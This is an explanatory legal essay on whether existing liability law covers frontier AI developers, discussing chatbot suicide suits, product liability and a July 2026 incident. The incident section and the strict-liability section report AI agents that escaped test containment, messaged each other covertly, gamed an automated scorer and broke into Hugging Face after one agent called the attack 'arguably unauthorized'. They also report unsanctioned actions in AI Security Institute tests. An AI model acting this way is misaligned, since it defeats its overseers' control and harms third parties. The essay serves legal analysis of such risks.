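# Should existing laws be adapted to govern frontier AI developers?

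## The question, the legal terms and a test case

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Many laws already apply to them. People injured by a defective product can sue its maker, hacking is a crime, consumer agencies can act against misleading advertising, and directors owe duties to their company. Courts and legislatures made nearly all of this law before such models existed, with human wrongdoers and finished products in mind. Lawyers, regulators and politicians disagree about whether it is enough as it stands or whether legislatures must amend parts of it or write new statutes.

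The answer may differ between bodies of law. Rules about misleading advertising depend on what a company told its customers, so it makes little difference that the product is an AI model. Rules that depend on intent are harder to apply when software does something that no person asked for.

### The legal terms

Common law is the set of rules that judges have built up case by case, following earlier decisions on similar facts. The duty of care, the obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others, developed this way. Judges can extend a common-law rule to a new technology without waiting for a legislature, but only when somebody brings a case, and the answer may take years. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. Courts interpret its words, sometimes generously, but they cannot add an offence that the legislature left out. An agency rule is subordinate to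 a statute. The legislature gives a regulator power over a field, and the regulator fills in the detail.

Regulators also publish guidance on how they interpret old statutes, and some used it early to apply those statutes to AI. In May 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) advised lenders on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires a lender to explain a refusal of credit. The bureau wrote that a lender could not use the excuse that its algorithm was too complex or too new to explain. This guidance did not need a vote in Congress, but a regulator's new leadership can withdraw guidance about as easily as the previous leadership issued it.

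The same act can break both criminal and civil law. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and must usually prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Most serious offences also have an intent requirement, meaning the accused must have had a guilty state of mind. The penalty is a fine or prison. In a civil case, a private person or a government body sues and normally has to show only that its version of events is more likely than not to be true. If the suit succeeds, the court may award damages, which compensate for loss, or grant an injunction, which orders the defendant to do something or to stop. The court may also order disgorgement, the surrender of profits from the wrong, or impose civil penalties, which are fines without a criminal conviction.

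Damages and prison are forms of ex post liability because they follow harm. They protect the public mainly because a company that expects to pay will take more care. An ex ante rule applies before anything has gone wrong. It might require a developer to test a model, obtain a licence or publish its safety practices. Injunctions can have features of both. In late September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a state court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by an outside group, according to a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express. If the court agreed, its order would work much like a licence condition, though it would come from an ordinary lawsuit.

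It also matters who did what with the model. The developer trains it. The deployer uses it in a product or service, as a bank does when it runs a customer-service assistant on another company's model. The user gives it a task. When harm follows, each can blame the other two, and shifting blame is easier when a developer releases a model openly and others modify it. Lawyers cited in The Indian Express's article consider liability for such open models less clear.

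### "No AI exemption", and the law that lags

Most arguments on this subject open with two claims. The first is that AI companies are not exempt from current law. The wording goes back at least to Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law. "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," she said when four federal agencies issued a joint statement on 25 April 2023 (FTC, 2023). The agencies were worried about discrimination in credit, housing and employment (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Federal agencies issue joint statement on potential for unlawful bias and discrimination*, 2023). Khan was addressing lenders, landlords and employers who used automated systems more than the firms that build large models.

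In September 2024 the FTC used the phrase again to announce Operation AI Comply, a set of five enforcement cases. Three were against schemes that promised easy income from online shops, one was against a firm selling a "robot lawyer", and one was against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. None of the five companies was a frontier developer. The commissioners voted unanimously to bring four of the cases but split three to two on Rytr. The Rytr case was the closest to a frontier developer's position because the FTC objected to a general tool that other people could misuse. In the other four, it objected to what the company had said about its own product.

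By September 2026 the slogan was being applied to frontier AI developers. Khan, no longer in office, wrote that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous or defective AI products. The Indian Express's article lists Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and the White House adviser David Sacks among those who agree that AI companies are liable. On 14 October eight state attorneys general acted on the same view, each suing OpenAI in their own state's courts over the design and marketing of ChatGPT without waiting for federal AI rules (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

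The claim is sound as a statement about coverage, but it is weaker than it looks. Even where the law has no exemption for AI, a claimant must still prove each element of a legal claim, meaning the separate facts it depends on. The CFPB's advice to lenders worked so well because lenders must explain a refusal whatever technology they use, and nobody has to establish what they intended or foresaw. AI companies can also invoke defences that aren't specific to AI. In suits over chatbots and teenage suicide, they have argued that free-speech protection and Section 230, the US statute that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, both cover a model's output. A federal court in Florida rejected the free-speech argument in 2025 in a case against the start-up Character AI.

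The second claim is that law lags behind technology. Stated that loosely, it can't be tested, and an old rule isn't necessarily outdated. Negligence law is older than the motor car and still works well enough for cars. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, gives a more exact version in The Indian Express's article. Negligence depends on foreseeable harm, which is difficult to show when a model misbehaves in a new way, and some crimes require an intention that no one at the company had. "You have the possibility of victims without perpetrators," he said. Catherine Sharkey of New York University expects many liability concepts to carry over easily, for instance to an AI-powered medical device that injures a patient, but thinks that fully autonomous agents will require larger changes. Both professors are predicting, because courts have decided very little on the point so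 far.

The two claims can both be true. A statute can cover OpenAI just as it covers any other business and still be useless against OpenAI if the statute depends on a fact that is missing whenever software acts on its own.

### What counts as a legal gap

A legal gap exists when no current rule covers a harm or risk, or when a rule covers it but requires proof that nobody can supply. Testing for a gap means choosing a particular harm and jurisdiction, finding the rule that comes closest to covering that harm, and establishing who may invoke it, what they must prove, where the proof would come from and what a court could then order. If a rule covers the harm but nobody can prove one of its elements, the reason they can't matters too.

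Sometimes the missing fact does not exist, as when a crime requires intent and no human intended anything. Then only changing the required element will help. In other cases the fact is in the developer's records. A claimant in an American civil suit can demand documents from the other side through discovery, so secrecy alone does not make a fact unprovable. But the claimant must first know enough to file a plausible suit. If nobody outside the company can learn that much, a transparency duty, which legally requires the company to publish or report certain facts, may solve the problem without changing the underlying rule.

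Many weaknesses in the law fall outside this definition of a gap. A victim may decide not to sue, a regulator may lack staff, or a penalty may be too small to notice. These problems might justify a bigger budget or a higher fine, but an existing rule still covers the harm. An undecided question is not yet a gap either, because a court may still decide it in the claimant's favour. However, tort law, the civil law of wrongs such as negligence, ordinarily compensates people for injuries and not for near misses. A danger that has hurt nobody may therefore not be covered by any rule unless an ex ante duty applies.

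### The Hugging Face incident

A case from July 2026 is useful for testing these distinctions because it is unusually well documented and nobody disputes its outline. Over several days that month, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little human supervision.

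OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had disabled some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability, and it relied on an isolated environment to contain the models. According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026, agents reached the public internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure between 11 and 13 July. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release; another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. OpenAI says the conduct was an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test. Its companion summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". It also reproduces reasoning text in which one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized"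 before going ahead.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published the fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the same day. Its staff worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

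The damage was modest compared with those numbers. The agents obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and said the only customer content involved was five datasets apparently connected with the tests.

Hugging Face, the victim, discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not know whose system it was. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own network only on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had reached the internet. It connected this activity to the intrusion and told Hugging Face on 20 July, then announced its involvement on 21 July.

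A court asking whether the break-in was foreseeable would start with the earlier signs. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents using a message channel they were not supposed to have, and some reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to a cyber test. They advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. They repaired the system, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders handling that response did not know about the message channel or grasp its significance, and concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

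Nearly all of this evidence came from OpenAI or passed through it. METR took no fee, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits from the company. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered, leaving out the May events, and could redact non-public information. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Because there was too much material to read, the investigators also relied on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. An outsider's knowledge of the case therefore depends largely on what OpenAI, the potential defendant, chose to share. These limits do not make the account wrong, and much of it embarrasses OpenAI.

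In this incident, OpenAI was developer, deployer and user at once, which simplifies the legal analysis because it has no careless customer to blame. But the main model was in internal deployment, meaning it was in use inside the company and not on the market, so a rule that applies only once a product goes on sale would not cover it.

Officials and activists nevertheless moved quickly. By early August, 15 state attorneys general had written to OpenAI that it might have violated state and federal law, and told it to preserve its records (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, filed the first lawsuit on 29 September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit had no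 merit.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, an old legal category for harm to a whole community. He says OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that the company had made 27 such cases public, and that the larger figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the allegations.

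Hugging Face does not plan to join them. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company had neither the time nor the resources for a legal fight and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, a Romanian report that draws on Politico. Because a claim for damages belongs to whoever suffered the loss, no court is likely to decide whether OpenAI was negligent towards the company its agents broke into unless Delangue changes his mind.

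## Suing a developer: negligence and product liability

Most of the people who have sued AI developers over injuries are relatives of chatbot users who died. They usually sue for both negligence, claiming that the company failed to take reasonable care, and product liability, claiming that what it supplied was defective. In the United States both are mainly state law, so courts in California, Florida and New York can apply different tests to the same chatbot.

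### Negligence, element by element

A plaintiff in negligence has to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage.

Duty is the easiest element of negligence to prove when a company's own user gets hurt. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the start-up, its two founders and Google in a Florida federal court after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app and killed himself in February 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that the defendants could owe a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025). She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, a request to end a case before the court hears evidence, so she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true.

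Suing is harder for someone attacked by a chatbot user. People generally have no duty to control another person's conduct or to warn that person's likely victims. Courts make exceptions for special relationships, such as the one between a psychotherapist and a patient who threatens somebody. The victim would have to argue for a similar exception, or show that the chatbot itself made the danger worse. In both situations the plaintiff needs evidence of what the company knew, such as test results, complaints and internal warnings.

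Breach means falling short of reasonable care. American judges sometimes express this as an inequality Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and would remove a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million loss. The expected loss is $5 million a year, so omitting the safeguard is negligent. With a frontier model, P is often unknown, particularly for behaviour nobody has seen before, and B includes any usefulness the model loses for other users.

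Courts rarely do this calculation. They look instead to a standard that exists outside the lawsuit, such as what competent surgeons do or what an engineering code requires. Frontier developers have no agreed code. Each writes its own safety policies and can change them. A plaintiff can use a company's departure from its own policy as evidence, though a court need not treat the policy as the legal minimum. A developer can also be found negligent even if its rivals act the same way. In 1932 Hand's court held a tug owner liable for going to sea without working radios, although few owners supplied them. Without an agreed standard, experts at trial are likely to disagree over what a careful AI company would have done, and one jury's answer does not bind the next.

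Some lawyers rely on negligence per se, the doctrine that breaking a safety law is enough, or nearly enough, to show breach. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises a motion that describes eight early suits against OpenAI. Four rely on negligence per se, and all four cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. One also cites the manslaughter law. The word "deliberately" is awkward for these plaintiffs because negligence claims ordinarily don't require proof of intent.

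To prove causation, a plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is close enough for a court to think it fair to blame the defendant. OpenAI disputes both in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, filed in August 2025. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company attributes the death at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT. The company also cites messages in which he said that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11 and that people he had appealed to for help had ignored him.

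To answer such arguments, a family needs the full chat logs and the model version and safeguards in use at the time. The developer holds most of this and may have withdrawn the model, in which case the family's experts cannot test it without the company's help. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a Senate subcommittee that her lawyers had read her son's last messages but that she could not, because Character Technologies claimed them as trade secrets. This was not a legal gap, because the evidence was secret but available to the court, though a family that has not sued has no comparable way to get such evidence.

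Damage is easy to show when somebody has died or suffered a bodily injury. Courts restrict claims for pure economic loss, which is money lost without injury to a person or property, because one careless act can cost an almost unlimited number of people money. California's Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Local businesses that had lost customers when residents moved out could not recover their lost income in negligence. An AI agent that took a payment network offline could cause the same kind of loss to thousands of firms that have no contract with the developer. Courts make exceptions for special relationships, and they might treat corrupted data as damaged property. Hugging Face, which lost credentials and data in the July 2026 break-in, might have to rely on one of those arguments.

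### Design defects, warnings and the meaning of "product"

Lawyers often call product liability strict, because the plaintiff does not have to prove that anyone was careless. For physical goods, American courts recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a cracked bottle. This category fits AI poorly, because everyone who uses a given version of a model gets the same model. A design defect is a danger built into every unit. A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a danger the maker knew or should have known about.

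The usual test for a design defect is whether the maker could have reduced the danger with a reasonable alternative design. This makes strict liability less strict than it sounds, because asking whether a better design was available is close to asking whether the designers took care. The test varies by state. New York plaintiffs must show that a safer design was feasible. Florida's Supreme Court has kept an older test, which asks whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. California plaintiffs can use the consumer test or show that the design caused the injury, in which case the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This shift in the burden of proof helps a plaintiff a great deal when the developer has all the technical records.

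An expert can show how a car's fuel tank could have been designed more safely. This is harder to do for a model, because retraining can change its behaviour in ways its makers did not plan. Plaintiffs therefore focus on safeguards around the model, or on instructions the company has shown it can give. Bowen Wan, an Amazon engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly guided her off her medication. Her parents' complaint relies on OpenAI's Model Spec, a public rulebook for how its models should behave. The rulebook makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule but gives its guidance on regulated medical advice lower authority, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The parents argue that OpenAI knew how to build a hard limit and could have built one for medical advice.

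The argument is good on feasibility but leaves out what users would lose. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week, and a ban on discussing prescriptions would affect many of them. The parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an overdose at 19, have a claim that avoids part of this difficulty. His mother told CBS News (*Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*) that OpenAI had removed programming that would have stopped such conversations. If that is true, the company had already used the safer design. OpenAI replied that the version Nelson used is no longer available and that it has kept strengthening its safeguards.

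Failure to warn is easier to plead than to prove. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers, and Judge Conway let that claim proceed with little discussion. At trial, a company can point to its terms of service, and a plaintiff can answer that a general caution does not disclose a specific danger. An on-screen warning also does nothing for bystanders, who do not see it.

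Product liability applies only to products, and courts have long refused to apply strict liability to ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two mushroom hunters who became gravely ill after relying on an encyclopedia, because the information in the book was not a product, even though the paper and binding were. Suits over software met a similar obstacle. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot User's Death Spurs Legal Query* describes earlier claims that failed because courts' definition of a product excluded algorithms.

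In *Garcia*, Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app, such as its lack of age checks, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Courts handling social-media addiction suits had drawn much the same line. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* calls the distinction illusory, because nobody can describe the app's defects without describing what the app says to people. The objection has force for chatbots because, although an age check is separable from the conversation, a model's tendency to flatter users appears only in what it says.

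The part of the decision about Google matters more for frontier developers. Garcia alleged that Google had developed the underlying technology, helped to integrate its models into the app and supplied cloud services. Conway let her argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component part. Google denied making any part of the app. If other courts followed Conway, a company that supplies its model to thousands of deployers could face claims over products it didn't design. Courts might treat an ordinary sale of access differently, however, because Garcia alleged much closer cooperation than that.

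### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 protects online services from liability for what other people post. It does not cover material that a service helped to create, and a chatbot generates its answers.

The closest ruling on generated text concerns advertising. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors who had lost money to fraudulent Facebook ads alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false statements. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2026) reports that the court refused Meta immunity in March 2026, reasoning that the scammers had supplied the idea but the new language was Meta's. In a related case, Meta kept its immunity because the plaintiffs had complained about how its algorithms amplified the ads. The *Bouck* investors still lost in June, when the court held that federal securities law displaced their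 claims. The court's reasoning on immunity favors plaintiffs in chatbot cases, but it comes from one trial court.

Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design rather than its content. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor, and on 9 June 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict. The judge had told jurors not to base liability on anything Section 230 protected.

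According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of what content she saw. Meta expects to win on appeal.

The First Amendment defence rests on the idea that awarding damages for speech restricts it. Character Technologies argued in *Garcia* that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. Judge Conway allowed the company to invoke its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". She did not rule that chatbot output is never speech, and she could have changed her mind after seeing evidence.

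Free-speech advocates still think the judge was wrong. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls the decision unfortunate, and Technology & Marketing Law Blog argues that words strung together are speech by definition, whoever the speaker is. Their argument that the output is speech is persuasive, but it does not follow that the defendants should have won, because courts award damages for some kinds of speech, such as defamation.

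No appeals court will decide the matter in this case. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a suit. The parties settled before any ruling on the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. Only one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, had failed by then. *Garcia* is therefore a precedent about what a plaintiff may plead, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

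### The cases still in court

In *Raine*, the parents allege that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn of known dangers. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated their suit with 11 others, which put the cases before one judge without deciding their merits. The Wan suit joined them in October 2026. The plaintiffs object to what they call a "sycophantic design", alleging that OpenAI built ChatGPT to please and validate people even when they were delusional or suicidal. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software based service". If the judge accepts that description, the product liability claims could fail while the negligence claims survive. National Law Review also expects AI companies to plead Section 230, but thinks that defense is unlikely to succeed. No reported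 ruling has yet decided whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its design was defective.

A related decision shows that the same conversations can support different claims. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the federal suit as a duplicate. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that he refused on 13 April 2026, because encouraging a user to harm himself is not necessarily the same defect as encouraging him to harm somebody else.

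In *St. Clair v. xAI*, the dispute so far is about where to hold the trial. Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator who has a child with xAI's owner, Elon Musk, sued the company in New York in January 2026, alleging that its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexualised images of her without her consent. Her claims include defective design, a manufacturing defect, negligence and unjust enrichment, according to MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026). xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring the case there. She told Fortune (2026) that the terms are irrelevant because her complaint is about images of her, not her own use of the platform.

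*Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit* (Clough, 2026) reports that a Texas federal judge refused on 20 October to dismiss xAI's suit. But in September a California judge had declined to pause a proposed class action over similar images or send it to Texas, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. Neither judge decided whether Grok is defective. xAI may have a better Section 230 argument than OpenAI because Grok's users asked for the images, though the model still made them. St. Clair has a separate problem with damage, because a New York federal court held in December 2025, in the gambling case *De Leon v. DraftKings*, that product liability in that state requires physical injury.

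The Florida State University suits test whether a developer is liable to people harmed by a user of its product. Phoenix Ikner is accused of killing two people and wounding others on the campus in April 2025. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, sued OpenAI in federal court on 10 May 2026. According to WUSF's *Family of FSU shooting victim sues OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT role* (2026), the complaint alleges that ChatGPT inflamed Ikner's delusions, answered his question about when the student union was busiest, and "failed to connect the dots". Cross (2026) reports in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* that a survivor, Reese Gourley, filed another suit in August.

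OpenAI says that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it added that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot's maker is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The argument about factual information is stronger against a claim about when the union was busiest than against one about months of encouragement. Joshi's lawyers deny that the First Amendment protects OpenAI's conduct. They could cite a 1997 appeals court decision that let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but that publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, and OpenAI has not. The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and OpenAI again asked the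 court to dismiss them, according to a 25 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). The court has not yet ruled on that request.

### The European directive

European Union legislation has answered several questions that American judges are still deciding. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 product liability law and applies to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 9 December 2026. It covers software however a company supplies it, including through the cloud, and makes providers of AI systems liable as manufacturers. It excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. Liability is strict, so the claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness.

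A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. To judge this, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release, its cybersecurity and the effect of updates, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). The covered harm includes medically recognised psychological injury. This would help some claimants who would lose under the New York rule.

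The rules on evidence matter most against a frontier developer. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, with safeguards for trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

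This system deals directly with facts already in the developer's records, but it leaves out several kinds of claim. Only natural persons can sue, so Hugging Face could not have used it. The directive does not cover pure economic loss. It also excludes information as such, and a developer may argue that a chatbot's harmful advice is information, not a fault in the software. That would bring the American argument over apps and ideas into European courts. In most countries, a manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence could help a developer whose model behaves in an unforeseen way.

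Parliaments have been slow to write the directive into national law. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found in June 2026 that only Hungary had adopted legislation and ten other countries had published drafts, some with notable differences. Ireland, where several large AI companies have their European headquarters, had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although its government said it would meet the deadline. Delay matters because a person generally cannot enforce an unimplemented directive against a private company. National courts can only interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows.

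Britain is behind the EU in treating software and AI as products. Its Law Commission, which advises on law reform, opened a consultation on the change in October 2026. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) predicts that the final report will come in late 2027, after which the government would decide whether to legislate.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, a presumption that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. Member states and the European Parliament never agreed on it, and the Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) describes this as a period of soul-searching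 about over-regulation. Negligence claims therefore remain under 27 sets of national rules. This affects businesses in particular, because they cannot use the product directive.

### The AI LEAD Act

The closest American counterpart is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let individuals and attorneys general sue developers under federal law for defective design and failure to warn. McCarty (2026), in *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI*, notes that software supplied as a service has typically carried less liability than goods. The bill would remove that advantage for AI, along with OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is only a service. It would help plaintiffs less with proof, because they would generally still have to show that the developer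 could reasonably have adopted a safer design.

Congress had not passed the bill by October 2026, when a House Democrat circulated a separate draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). A week earlier, Hawley had announced another proposal, on AI agents. It would make companies liable for recklessly designing agents and users liable for recklessly deploying them, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Recklessness ordinarily means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a plaintiff would have to prove more about the defendant's fault than negligence law already requires.

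## Liability without proof of fault

In contrast to Hawley, other reformers want to drop proof of fault altogether, at least when an AI agent causes harm that nobody asked it to cause. The choice matters more because the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, while experts doubt that American law covers rogue agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The common law already holds some people liable even when they were careful, through strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities and vicarious liability for other people's actions.

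### Abnormally dangerous activities

A company that blasts rock with explosives must pay for any damage it causes, even if it took every reasonable precaution. The same goes for someone who keeps a tiger. These activities stay dangerous however careful people are, so the law puts the cost on whoever chose to do them. The claimant still has to prove causation and damage, and the harm must come from the danger that makes the activity abnormal. If the blasting company's van hits a pedestrian on the way to the site, the pedestrian has to prove negligence.

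To decide which activities qualify, many American judges use section 520 of the Second Restatement of Torts, a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. It lists six factors:

1. a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings;
2. the likelihood that the harm will be great;
3. the inability to eliminate the risk through reasonable care;
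4. the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage;
5. the inappropriateness of the activity to the place where it happens;
6. the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

A Mondaq article applies these factors to the AI break-ins of July 2026 and concludes that the question "isn't a close call". The article gives only the claimant's side, though a developer would have an answer on each factor. It also treats the factors as elements that a claimant must prove, but a judge weighs them together and no single one is decisive.

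To show a high degree of risk, a claimant can point to real intrusions at more than one company. Shortly after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations during a test that an outside partner had misconfigured. Two of the three did not know until Anthropic called them. A developer would reply that a few intrusions are weak evidence of the degree of risk unless the total number of tests is known, and that stealing credentials does not obviously harm people, land or belongings.

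The likely size of the harm depends on whether the judge looks at what happened or at what could have happened. Hugging Face lost some data and had to clean up its systems, and nobody was hurt. The same skills used against a hospital or a power grid could kill people, but a claimant would need expert evidence that this was a real prospect.

The hardest of the six questions is whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave agents internet access and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 test sessions. In the worst episode that Mondaq describes, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project and invented online personas to press the maintainer to accept it. Because the institute had allowed the access, failed containment does not explain the behaviour. A developer can answer that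 the institute, like everyone else, could have kept its agents offline. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in 1990, in a case about a toxic chemical that leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. It refused to impose strict liability on the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical, because ordinary care could have prevented the leak and so negligence law was enough.

Evidence that OpenAI ignored warnings weakens Hugging Face's argument that care would not have helped. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and the best-known advocate of strict liability for AI, wrote in July that OpenAI's precautions were "not obviously careless" (Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*). OpenAI later disclosed the warning signs of May and June, which make the incident a less convincing example of a danger that reasonable care would not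 prevent.

The claimant has the better argument on common usage. Hundreds of millions of people use AI models, but only a few companies train the most capable ones. Courts treat blasting as uncommon even though many people drive through the tunnels it creates. A developer would try to describe its activity more broadly, as software testing, which thousands of firms do.

The factor about place suits a case about dynamite stored beside houses, but it fits model testing poorly, because a developer's own data centre seems a proper place to test a model. A claimant could argue, though, that no machine with a route to the internet is a proper place to test hacking skills. Value to the community favours the developer, because testing is how companies find dangerous abilities before they release a model. But that argument is weaker when the containment was poor, because a developer can get most of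 the benefit without exposing strangers to the risk.

A judge could reasonably decide either way. Some states may prefer the newer Third Restatement, which requires only that the activity be uncommon and create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. That version helps claimants by leaving out the activity's location and value. It would do little for Hugging Face, because nothing physical was damaged.

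### Why an AI agent is not an employee

Under the doctrine of respondeat superior, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose, trained and supervised them well. The usual justification is that the employer directs the work, profits from it, and can prevent accidents or spread their cost better than most employees. Weil points out that OpenAI would have had to pay if one of its human employees had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise.

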